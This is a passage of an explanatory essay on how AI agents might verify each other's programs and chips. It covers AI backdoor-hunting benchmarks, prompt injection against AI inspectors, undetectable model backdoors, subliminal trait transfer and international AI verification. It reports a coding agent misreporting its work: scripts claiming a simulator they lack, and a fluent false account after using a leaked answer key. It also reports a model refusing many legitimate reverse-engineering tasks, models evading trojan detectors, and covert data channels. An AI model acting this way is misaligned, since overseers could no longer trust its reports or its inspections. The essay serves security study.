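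A would struggle to use this on B over the internet. Network delays often vary by thousandths of a second, long enough for a processor to carry out millions of instructions, and B could pass the problem to another machine. The result would also apply only to the moment of starting, so B could load a different program afterwards.

### What two agents could learn from a Bell test

A and B could run a Bell test if each controlled a quantum device in a sealed room. A high score would assure them that no outsider, not even the devices' maker, knew their key. But key distribution assumes that the two parties trust each other, since either could give the key to anyone. It would therefore not settle A's doubts about B.

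The score comes from measurements on particles, not from the software on B's computer, so B could replace P with a program that leaks all of A's data without changing the score. In 2013 Ben Reichardt, Falk Unger and Umesh Vazirani showed that a person can use many rounds of the CHSH game to check the calculations of two quantum computers. Like the proofs from an untrusted fast chip, this check confirms an answer but not what else the machine does with the data. Bell tests can certify random numbers and secret keys, but not that a computer is running a particular program.

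## AI as the inspector of programs and chips, 2025 to 2026

Even if A knows which bytes B's computer is running, somebody still has to work out what those bytes do. The usual way is to read the source code and then check or trust the tools that translated it. An inspector that could read every instruction in a binary would need neither the source code nor an honest compiler. If it could also read every transistor in a chip, it would not need an honest foundry. People can do some of this work, but they are too slow to examine more than a tiny share of the programs and chips in use. AI agents are much faster, and researchers have been testing whether they are good enough.

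### Backdoors in binaries

Reverse engineering a program means working out what it does from its binary. The main tool is a decompiler, which turns machine instructions back into something like C. The result is hard to read because compiling rearranges the code and usually discards the names programmers gave its parts. A function with a helpful name in the source code may come back as "FUN_00130550".

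Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) describe a test called BinaryAudit in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*. They added backdoors by hand to several open-source network programs, such as the web server lighttpd, and compiled them. They then gave the binaries to AI agents, along with free tools that included Ghidra, a decompiler created by the NSA. In most tasks an agent had to give the address of the backdoored function. Some of the binaries were clean, so the team could count false alarms.

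Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic, found the lighttpd backdoor within five minutes. It first searched the files for suspicious words and found none. It then listed the operating system functions the program used and noticed one that runs shell commands. Decompiling the code that called this function showed that the server would run any command an outsider sent in a certain part of a web request. The backdoor's name was still in the file and helped reveal it, much as a stray name did with Thompson's compiler.

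Claude Opus 4.6 did best in the February 2026 results, but passed only 49% of the tasks. The team had not tried hard to hide the backdoors, and thought a skilled person could find them fairly easily. In dnsmasq, a program that hands out network addresses, they added seven lines that ran the contents of a network message as a command. Opus 4.6 found the exact instruction, but concluded that it belonged to a legitimate dnsmasq feature that runs scripts, without ever checking where the command came from.

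The models also reported backdoors in clean programs 28% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro described code that ran one of a program's settings as a command, but the source contained no such code.

Quesma's later ranking of 26 models, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, puts Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first, also with 49% of the backdoors found. It raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% at its highest effort setting and raised no false alarms.

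False alarms matter because most programs are clean. Suppose one program in 10,000 has a backdoor and an inspector performs like Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In a million programs, it would find 49 of the 100 backdoors and wrongly flag about 170,000 clean programs, roughly 3,500 for each backdoor found. Grabowski and colleagues would want a false alarm rate below 0.001%. To show that an inspector meets that standard, testers would need it to check about 300,000 clean programs without a single false alarm. BinaryAudit has 33 tasks, so GPT-5.2 Codex's record of no false alarms there is weak evidence that it meets the standard.

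### Understanding larger programs

The top models on BinaryAudit date from early 2026, and newer models have done much better at reverse engineering in general. In *CrackMeBench*, David and Gervais (May 2026) gave three models small programs that accept only a certain password, file or serial number. Given five minutes per program, GPT-5.5 found an accepted answer for 11 of 12, Claude Opus 4.7 for seven, and Kimi K2 for five. But these programs had only 17 to 54 lines of source code.

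In *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) tested models on programs of more realistic size. Specialists spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 programs, averaging about 17,000 lines each, and the grading tools. They kept the programs private so that no model could have seen the source code during training. They made 262 binaries from the programs and set six tasks for each binary. In one group of tasks, the agent had to trigger hidden features of a game that normal play could not reach.

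| Model | Binaries with a gradable result | Solved all six tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 31.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 26.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 12.5% |

Astra has fewer results because it often refused a task on safety grounds. If refusals count as failures, it solved 57% of the binaries. Spence's team also ran a test without safeguards or spending limits, in which Astra solved 88.0% of the binaries in a single attempt on average and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 82.1%. With four attempts, Astra solved 99.2% at least once. Some of the researchers work at OpenAI and Anthropic. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the programs are private.

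These scores are far higher than those on BinaryAudit, but A could use such results more easily than it could trust them. The 99.2% figure depends on a grader that knew the right answers. Astra failed 126 of its 1,048 attempts, and on 69 binaries it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A would receive four reports that might conflict, and would have no grader to pick the correct one. The agents in the game tasks also knew that hidden features existed, whereas an inspector looking for a backdoor in P does not know whether there is one. If the inspector finds nothing, A cannot run a test to confirm that.

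B could also make P harder to read. Spence and colleagues wrapped some binaries in the kind of protective layers that companies use to prevent copying. On otherwise identical binaries, this cut Sol's average from 4.69 tasks out of six to 2.50 and Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32, but Astra's fell by only 0.10. A can refuse to deal with a program that someone has deliberately made hard to read, but an analyst who has to study real malware cannot.

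*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) divided reverse engineering into eight stages and recorded where nine Claude and GPT-5 models failed on 88 puzzles. On hard puzzles, the models usually recovered the structure of the program but did not work out what it did. Few of these attempts succeeded with a larger budget.

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, asked 24 novices and 24 experts to analyse two small binaries, one with a language model's help and one without. The model's help raised the novices' understanding by about 98%, to the experts' level. The experts gained little, and false statements from the model sometimes misled them, particularly about security flaws. The researchers recruited participants in 2024 and 2025, so newer models might help experts more.

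A report can also be wrong about how the agent reached its answer. In 2026 Quarkslab asked Anthropic's Claude Code to recover hidden text from protected programs and to supply a script that did the same. The agent wrote in the opening lines of several scripts that they ran the program's code in a simulator, but they contained no simulator and just printed the answer. In one session the agent found an answer key that the testers had left in its folder, and gave the right answer with a fluent but false account of the decryption.

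### Trojans in chip designs

Most of the tests on chips use design files, which suit language models because they are text. In *TrojanLoC*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with about 4,000 small designs in Verilog and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 add trojans to them, which gave more than 17,000 infected versions. They used a language model trained on chip code to turn each design into a list of numbers, and trained a second program to sort those lists into clean and infected. The system scored up to 0.99 for detecting trojans, where 1 means finding every trojan with no false alarms. It also ranked the lines of each design by how suspicious they were, and the malicious lines consistently came in the top 3% to 5%.

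The score is high, but the test was easier than real use. About 80% of the designs were infected, whereas a real buyer would expect almost none to be. GPT-4.1 wrote the trojans in both the training and test designs, so the detector was not tested on trojans from an attacker with a different style.

Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanGYM*, tested trojan detectors against attackers that adapt. Language models added a trojan to a design, learned whether a detector had caught it, and tried again, with up to four attempts in total. On the first attempt, 12.5% of the trojans escaped detection, and after four attempts 36% did. For the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, 69% escaped after four attempts.

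Even these figures overstate the detector's success, because the researchers counted designs that did not work as failures to escape. Of Opus 4.5's 16 designs, 12 worked, and 11 of those escaped detection. The detector was a smaller kind of neural network that examines how the parts of a circuit connect, so a language model used as the detector might be harder to evade. The attackers also received the detector's verdict after each attempt. A could prevent this by keeping its inspector private, like the second compiler in Wheeler's method.

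Neither detector examines a physical chip. Sreekumar and colleagues assume that the attacker does not control the factory, and Xiao and colleagues note that trojans can also be inserted during manufacture. To inspect a finished chip, an AI would need images of it, and even perfect image analysis could not distinguish standard cells that look identical under an electron microscope. AI inspection is more promising for finding a backdoor in the design itself, like the one in the Shanghai Fudan card chip, but only if the maker shares the design.

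### Attacks on the inspector

B supplies the binary that A's inspector reads, so B can include content meant for the inspector. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) showed that text inside a program can lead a language model to propose actions that its user never requested. Planted text can also create false agreement between tools, because an inspector that sees the same text in three tools may count it as three pieces of evidence for a claim. In a test with three common tools, a rule that counted supporting records accepted all 32 false claims. A rule that first grouped the records by origin rejected all 32 and still accepted 32 true ones.

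In April 2026, Lam and Nguyen (2026) reported in *All Your Reverse Engineering Tools Are Belong to US* that they had used AI to help find flaws in four widely used reverse engineering tools, including Ghidra. The flaws let an attacker run code on the analyst's computer, so a malicious file could take over the machine being used to examine it.

The inspection adds the model, the company that trained it, the decompiler and the inspector's computer to the TCB of A's belief about B. A can run the inspection on an isolated machine, which limits the damage from an attack but does not ensure that the report is correct.

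### What no inspector can do for every program

Some limits would remain even if the models read programs perfectly. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as accepting a secret password, unless every program has that property or none does.

Fred Cohen, one of the first researchers to study computer viruses, argued in 1984 that no inspector can always tell whether a program spreads copies of itself. Somebody could write a program that runs the inspector on the program's own code, spreads if the answer is "harmless", and does nothing if the answer is "virus", so either answer would be wrong.

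These results rule out a single procedure that gives a correct answer about all programs, so any inspector that always gives an answer will sometimes be wrong. An attacker who has a copy of the inspector can look for programs that it misjudges. It is still possible to establish what one particular program does, as the seL4 team did for their kernel. An inspector can also answer "I cannot tell", and A can treat that answer as a failed inspection. Some harmless programs would then fail, but an honest B could rewrite P in a simpler form that passes.

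### Undetectable backdoors in models

If B is an AI agent, much of its behaviour comes from a language model, and A's inspector would have to examine the model too. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir described backdoors that no practical inspector can find, if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. In their example, a bank hires a contractor to train a model that decides loan applications, and the contractor wants to be able to get any application approved by changing it slightly.

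One method hides a digital signature check in the model, which then approves any application whose small details contain a valid signature. The bank could test the model on as many applications as it liked, but it would never produce a valid signature without the contractor's secret key. Someone who read the model's structure might still notice the check.

The other method resists even that. It applies to a simple kind of neural network that begins with random numbers, which training then combines. The contractor draws those numbers from a distribution that looks ordinary but contains a pattern along a secret direction. Adding a small secret change to an application then reverses the network's answer. Even with the complete network and all the training data, an inspector, human or AI, could not tell it from a network without the pattern unless they could solve a mathematical problem that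 cryptographers believe is infeasible.

The proof for this second method covers simple networks, not large language models. The method also requires the contractor to choose the starting numbers, so the bank could defend itself by checking how the model was made instead of inspecting the model. It could insist on starting numbers from a public source that nobody controls and have someone else repeat the training.

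In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan, Jonathan Shafer and Neekon Vafa showed that people can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose a program should multiply its input by 3, but an attacker has made it give a wrong answer for 7. The user picks a random number, say 5, adds it to 7, and asks for the answers for 12 and 5. The program returns 36 and 15, which differ by 21, the correct answer for 7. The program never receives 7, so the backdoor is not triggered. The method works only for functions with a simple mathematical structure and does not yet extend to language models.

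### Where the inspector comes from

A's inspector is a trained model, so A has to ask the same question about it as about B. Thompson's compiler had source code that specified what a clean compiler should do, and Wheeler could compare the binary with it. A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training program, data and starting numbers, but a person could read all of these and still not know how the model will behave. Two untampered training runs with different starting numbers produce different models, so a mismatch between them would not be evidence of tampering.

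Earlier models now also help make later ones. GPT-4.1 wrote the trojans that Xiao's detector learned from, and GPT-4 wrote those for Sreekumar's. Xiao's detector therefore has no examples of any kind of trojan that GPT-4.1 never produces. Spence's team used Astra and Claude Opus 4.8 to look for shortcuts in their test before they ran it, and Astra then ranked first on it. Nothing suggests that this distorted the result, but Astra's score would have been inflated if it had used a shortcut it hadn't reported.

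*RTLGuard* (2026) points out that companies with secret chip designs may avoid cloud AI services and run their own small specialized model, often one that outsiders trained and whose full training history nobody can verify. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) examines how a dishonest trainer could make such a model write normal Verilog until a certain phrase appears in a request, then add a trojan that nobody can remove after manufacture. Both papers propose defences, but these have to work without a list of the possible triggers.

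In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning*, they instructed a model to love owls, had it generate lists of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on the numbers alone. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before. In a similar experiment, a model that gave harmful advice passed on some of that tendency through numbers alone.

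This resembles Thompson's attack, since somebody could read every line of the training data and find nothing wrong. But Thompson's backdoor copied itself exactly, while this copying is partial and generally failed when the two models had different starting points. The researchers proved that if two models start from the same numbers, a small enough training step on any of the first model's output moves the second towards the first. The experiments mostly followed a trait from one model to the next, so they are weak evidence about what would survive many generations. They do suggest taking an inspector's training data from an unrelated family of models, a precaution like Wheeler's.

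### Several inspectors, or checkable evidence

A could also use several inspectors. Suppose three of them each find 49% of backdoors and wrongly flag 17% of clean programs, as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did, and their mistakes are independent.

| A rejects the program if | Backdoors found | Clean programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The only inspector objects | 49% | 17% |
| Any of three objects | 87% | 43% |
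| At least two of three object | 48% | 8% |
| All three object | 12% | 0.5% |

No rule improves both columns much. Rejecting a program when any inspector objects catches most backdoors but would also reject nearly half of all honest partners. The inspectors' independence is also doubtful. Models from different companies may have learned from the same public text and from each other's output, and they may all use Ghidra. If they do, and B's program exploits a mistake in Ghidra's output, every inspector would get the same false output. Three inspectors from different model families, using different decompilers, would provide better evidence than ten copies of the best one.

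The other possibility is to require evidence that A can check without trusting the inspector. For a backdoor this is often easy. An inspector that claims to have found a secret password can supply it, and A can try it on an isolated copy of P. This test would have exposed Gemini's invented backdoor at once, because the command would not have run. False alarms would also do much less harm, so A could let many inspectors object.

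Showing that P has no backdoor is harder, but an AI could write a formal proof that A's proof checker could verify. This works for ordinary code, but nobody knows how to formally state and prove that no cleverly worded request will make a large language model misbehave.

B could avoid this problem by keeping the language model inside a small program that controls everything the model can send. The proof would then need to cover only that program, and a backdoor in the model could not leak A's data through any channel the program controls. This design is Anderson's reference monitor with an AI model as the untrusted software. The proof would still assume that B's processor enforces the boundary between the program and the model, which A cannot verify by inspecting the binary.

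## Whether verification between AI agents can end without trusting anyone

If B keeps its language model inside a small program that somebody has proved correct, A still has to rely on B's processor to run that program. A sceptic would say that something like this happens whatever method A chooses. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every check uses a tool.
2. Every tool has a maker.
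3. Anyone who uses a tool without having checked its maker must trust the maker's intentions.
4. Nobody can check every maker, so every check depends on somebody's good intentions.

Thompson's moral, that you can't trust code you did not create yourself, is a special case of this.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of AI agents, even if it isn't quite true of people. A person can compare a printout of hex0 with its source code using little more than eyes and patience. A can't make the comparison without relying on a chip, because A's own reasoning is a program running on one.

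The second premise also holds, even though some of the things A relies on have no maker, such as the speed of light and the theorem that lets a slow chip check a fast one. A needs clocks to use the speed of light and a program to use the theorem, and people make both. A can make some tools itself, such as a private compiler or its own share of a ceremony's secret, but only on a computer that came from somebody else.

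The third premise is the weak one, because it uses "trust" in two senses. In the engineers' sense, A trusts any tool it relies on, because the tool's failure could hurt A. But this doesn't mean A must believe the tool's maker means well. One way to test whether A depends on the maker's good intentions is to ask whether A would still be safe if the maker wanted to harm it.

Verification can sometimes work even if the maker of a component is malicious. A malicious foundry can make the fast chip, because the slow chip will reject wrong answers. A malicious company can build the devices for a Bell test, because answers prepared in advance cannot reach the required score. Both compilers in Wheeler's check can come from malicious programmers, provided they did not plant the same backdoor. An old compiler can also come from a malicious programmer, if it was released before anyone had thought of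 the program that agent A wants to check.

In these cases A relies on mathematics, physics, the independence of two makers, or a maker's inability to foresee how people would use the tool. All four need assumptions that the sceptic can attack, but none of those assumptions is simply that a particular maker is good.

### Why agents need each other's true code

Game theorists have studied what two programs could achieve if each could read the other's code. Their standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. But when they choose separately, each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

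In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the game in which players submit programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes a simple program for this game, IsMeBot, which cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit IsMeBot, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching, because IsMeBot will defect against any other program. Tennenholtz called such a pair a program equilibrium. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the same program already appears in work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

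IsMeBot cooperates only with an identical program, so adding a comment to one copy makes both defect. A program that runs the other to predict its move also fails, because two such programs would wait for each other forever. Later researchers designed programs that reason about each other's code, including one that cooperates if its own cooperation implies the other's. But reading code does not guarantee cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that any equilibrium of the original game survives when programs play it, so two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

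All of this assumes that the code each program reads is the code the other one runs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) states that its results hold when each party has full visibility into the other's "true operating procedures". If B can show A a copy of IsMeBot while running a program that defects, A cooperates and is cheated. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, recalls a tournament in which many programs cooperated with any opponent whose code contained a phrase meaning "I will cooperate with you". A program could include that phrase and still defect.

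Even an AI agent's true code may not be enough to verify it. Marcellino, in *Joey Marcellino's Shortform*, doubts that superintelligent AIs could prove things about each other's source code, since that code will probably be a neural network. The small program around B's model would help, because A would only need a proof about that program.

A does not need certainty to cooperate, though. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 to A, declining to deal with B is worth 1, and being cheated is worth 0. Let p be the probability that B's claim about its program is true, and suppose B cooperates if the claim is true and cheats if it is false. Cooperating is then worth 3p to A on average, which is more than 1 if p is above 1/3, so A could accept quite weak evidence.

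Now suppose A loses 97 if it is cheated. Cooperating is worth 3p − 97(1 − p), or 100p − 97, where p is the probability that B's claim is true. This exceeds the 1 that A gets by declining only if p is above 0.98, so if A thinks the claim is 90% likely to be true, it should decline. With a perfect check, A would cooperate 90% of the time and decline otherwise, for an average of 2.8, so the check is worth 1.8 to A. But a check is worth nothing to A if it relies on a component that A thinks has more than a 2% chance of deceiving it, unless another check makes up for that.

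### Building a shared machine

In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about AI, Wei Dai (2008) suggested a way around the question of what B is running. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge, and Dai thought two AIs might find merging much more attractive. They could build a third AI that tries to maximize a weighted average of their values, and give it all their information and property. Each would only have to verify the new AI once, while they were building it, which Dai thought seemed much easier than proving what an existing AI runs.

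Part of the appeal is that A and B would begin with an empty machine. They could also make the handover safe by programming the new machine to act exactly as A would have if B fails to hand over its property, and exactly as B would have if A fails to. Then neither loses by going first.

Somebody still has to supply the parts. If B supplies the processor, A has to trust B again, and a neutral supplier would be a third party that both have to trust. Instead, each could bring its own computer to run the agreed program, and the shared property would move only when both computers give the same instruction. A trojan in B's computer could then block a payment but not make one, though it could still leak any data on that computer.

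Watching the construction is also difficult, because each agent has reason to fear the other's instruments. In *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one contributor argued that getting two agents to trust a jointly built machine is the same as the original problem. Another replied that it is easier, because neither agent controls the surroundings on neutral ground, whereas an agent controls everything in its own machine.

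The reply is persuasive about the machine they build together, but not about anything B keeps elsewhere. The first contributor pointed out that an agent could secretly build a second successor that does not cooperate, or fail to shut itself down. A contributor called PaulK noted a similar gap in auditing a computer's records, which can show that a certain program ran but not that it was the only one running. He suggested making the other party solve hard puzzles that use up its spare computing power, much as Gligor and Woo leave malware no spare memory. This works only if A knows how much computing power B has, and somebody objected that B might have found a faster way to solve the puzzles.

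Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can change their own goals. They could agree to adopt a common goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify that everyone had done so. He noted that this might stop working when only two groups remain, because there would be no third party.

### Inspecting a warhead

Nuclear powers face a version of this problem. According to *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, mostly covered missiles and bombers. One reason was that nobody could easily verify the dismantling of a warhead without learning its design secrets. A state could hand over a fake and keep the real warhead, so an inspector needs proof that the object in the container is genuine. The state that owns it, the host, wants the inspector to learn nothing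 else.

Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to verify nuclear warheads without revealing secret measurements by using information barriers, devices that measure an object's radiation and show only whether it passes. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, explain that the host must be confident that the device cannot leak the measurements, while the inspector must be confident that the result comes from a real measurement and that the host has no hidden switch to fake a pass. The inspector may also want to examine the device afterwards, but by then it has handled secret data. Some prototypes ran on commercial software as complex as Windows XP, and in about thirty years of research nobody had built a device that both sides would accept.

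In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to compare two objects that leaves no secret in the finished measurement. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a working version, which passes neutrons through an object onto detectors, where they leave bubbles that can be counted. The host secretly exposes each detector beforehand to the opposite of a real warhead's image, so that the two images add up to the same number everywhere, say 1,000.

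| Part of the image | Bubbles already there | Real warhead adds | Total | Fake adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 600 | 800 |
| Right | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,000 |

An inspector of a real warhead sees an image that is flat apart from random variation and learns nothing about the design, while a fake leaves a mark on the image.

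The host could cheat by preparing a detector to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host offers several sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which to use with a reference warhead and which with the object under inspection. *ZKPs* (2020) describes a simple version with two sealed films. A host with a fake would have to prepare one film for the real warhead and the other for the fake, and the inspector's random choice would swap them half the time. The host's chance of going undetected ten times in a row is one in 1,024. The detectors contain no electronics, so neither side can tamper with them electronically or use them to spy.

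The inspector's confidence therefore depends on the reference as well as on a random choice that the host could not predict. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that any comparison with a reference is only as useful as the reference is authentic. Kütt and Glaser mention that inspectors could supervise the random selection of a warhead from a missile or other delivery system. This should yield a real one, because a state that put fakes on its own missiles would be disarming itself. The inspector still relies on the host wanting to keep a working arsenal, but not on its honesty.

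### A processor older than the task

Kütt and Glaser tried a different way to build an information barrier, using an Apple IIe home computer with a MOS 6502 processor, both made in the early 1980s. The 6502 design dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip and reconstructed its whole circuit.

The program is about 4,000 bytes long. It sorts the gamma rays from an object into twelve energy ranges and compares the counts with those from a reference. For each range, it squares the difference between the two counts, divides by the reference count, and adds the result to a total. For example, a range with 400 counts in the reference and 440 in the measurement adds 40² ÷ 400, or 4. In 150 measurements of each, the device clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added.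 A measurement would take two or three minutes at the radiation levels expected in a real inspection, though nobody tested the device on a warhead.

A processor this simple leaves little room for a hidden switch. Kütt and Glaser also argue that its makers, even if they were hostile, could not have planned a backdoor to defeat the inspection device, because in the 1970s nobody had designed the device, its software or the test it performs. This assurance lasts longer than trust in a company's good intentions, which can change next year, because it rests on what engineers in 1975 could not have known about a device from 2019.

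The argument applies only if the chip is actually old. Factories still make the 6502, and a host could put a new chip with a hidden switch inside an old package. Kütt and Glaser planned to compare chips with the known circuit using X-ray microscopes, or to confirm their age and origin directly. An inspector would then rely on the microscope or on records. The prototype also contains two new circuit boards, one with a chip that turns the detector's signals into numbers. A hidden switch in that chip could falsify the data before the 6502 received it.

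A 6502 could not run a language model, but it could do a small final step for A, such as comparing two short fingerprints. A would still need a reliable way to obtain them.

### Agreements between states about AI

Governments may one day want to verify each other's promises about AI, and researchers have begun to design ways to do so. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) explains why nuclear inspections are an imperfect guide. Inspectors can tell uranium for power stations from uranium for weapons by its enrichment, but a permitted computation in a data centre leaves no physical traces that distinguish it from a forbidden one.

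Some proposals build verification into the chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement under which states would add verification hardware to a significant share of their data centre chips. Each state would use it to show that it was complying, and the others would retaliate if it stopped. This would do little for a state that doubts the chips' maker, for the same reason that attestation could not have settled the dispute about Nvidia's H20. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a recommendation that the designs of the checking circuits be published so that outsiders can audit them. Publishing a design makes a deliberate backdoor in it easier to find, but it does not show that the factory followed the design.

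The same paper describes an earlier proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which the two sides agree on a neutral computer cluster that both trust, and rerun parts of the disputed work there. Shavit thought mathematical proofs would take too much computing power at this scale. But the neutral cluster would still need a supplier and guards, as would Dai's jointly built AI.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that no longer needs a processor both sides trust. They build on earlier plans, including *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), that would monitor a data centre's network. The device sits on the cables between the data centre and the outside world, and it works as follows:

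1. It overwrites the parts of each message in which the data centre's operator could hide information, and sends messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals nothing.
2. It calculates hashes of the contents and sends only those to the inspector.
3. An optical splitter, a passive part that divides the light in a fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives.
4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random. The operator must send the matching data to a secure facility that checks it without showing it to the inspector.

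Some of the overwritten parts have to be random, and a side that chose the random numbers alone could use them to send a hidden message. Both sides therefore supply a number. Each commits to its number, for example by publishing a hash of it, before either reveals one. The device combines the two bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. If either number is random, so is the result. This is a setup ceremony with two participants, and each has to trust only itself.

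With 3,200 random checks, the inspector has a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreports one record in a thousand. Each side relies on its own processors and watches the other's through the splitters. Cankaya and colleagues describe the root of trust as physics, because the operator can see the hashes but cannot interfere with the copy that reaches the inspector.

Nobody has yet built the device, and the design leaves a good deal uncovered. It monitors one route, so people would still have to make sure that the data centre has no other, such as a hidden radio. Language models are also hard to rerun exactly, so an operator could hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that an operator with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could smuggle out about 40 million bits a second, enough to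 copy a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect that better methods of repeating the model's work could close most of this gap.

It also cannot find undeclared data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so one of the checks it considers gives high confidence only if virtually all the relevant clusters are monitored. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) limits its survey of enforcement methods to specialized AI chips and leaves open whether consumer graphics cards could be used to break an agreement. Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They acknowledge that many of the ideal technical methods do not exist yet, but argue that physical inspections can often replace them. The inspecting side then relies on people it chose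 instead of the other side's equipment.

### Independence as a place to stop

Most of these methods rely on some parties being independent, so A needs parties that are unlikely to cheat together. Two friendly companies in the same country could easily cooperate, or receive the same secret order. Rivals are a better choice. For example, A could accept a result only when a Chinese chip and an American chip both confirm it. Each government may be willing to deceive A, but neither has much reason to help the other do it. A can do better still by being one of the parties itself, as in a setup ceremony.

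Adding independent parties protects against a failure only if all of them would have to be dishonest to cause it. Suppose three companies each have a 5% chance of being dishonest, independently of one another. If forging a result requires all three to cheat, the chance that all three are dishonest is one in 8,000. But if each holds a copy of A's data, any one of them can leak it, and the chance that at least one is dishonest is about 14%. B has promised to keep A's data private, so bringing in more makers helps A only if they confirm what B's computer is doing without seeing the data.

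### The sceptic's reply

The sceptic can answer that these methods spread out trust in people's intentions but do not remove it. A believes that two chip makers are independent because of what it has learned about their owners, staff and suppliers, much of it from the companies themselves. When A relies on rivals not to help each other, it is judging what they want. Trusting an old chip also depends on a judgement about what people could foresee. The engineers of the 1970s could not have planned for an inspection in 2019, but whoever supplies the chip today knows what it is for.

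The same reply applies to the mathematical and physical methods. Anyone who relies on digital signatures assumes that an expert who learned to forge them would have told people. Somebody has to seal the rooms for a Bell test, and a supplier provides the optical splitter. If A traces any of these methods back far enough, it reaches a person whose conduct it has not checked.

Much of this reply is right. Every method in use still requires A to make some judgement about other people, and the more elaborate methods can hide those judgements. But the reply supports only the claim that some fact about people is always necessary, which is weaker than the original conclusion that some party's good intentions are always necessary. For example, the judgement that two companies did not plant the same backdoor is a judgement about people, but it can be true even if the companies are not both honest.

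The difference can also decide what A does. Suppose A needs to be 98% sure before it cooperates. One maker with a 5% chance of deceiving A does not meet that standard. Now suppose that two such makers would both have to cheat, and that there is also a 1% chance of a common cause corrupting both, the kind of shared flaw that limited the setup ceremonies. A can then be about 98.8% sure and should cooperate. If the chance of a common cause is 3%, A can be only about 96.8% sure and should decline. The sceptic is then right in practice, because A's decision depends on how well it knows what the two makers have in common.
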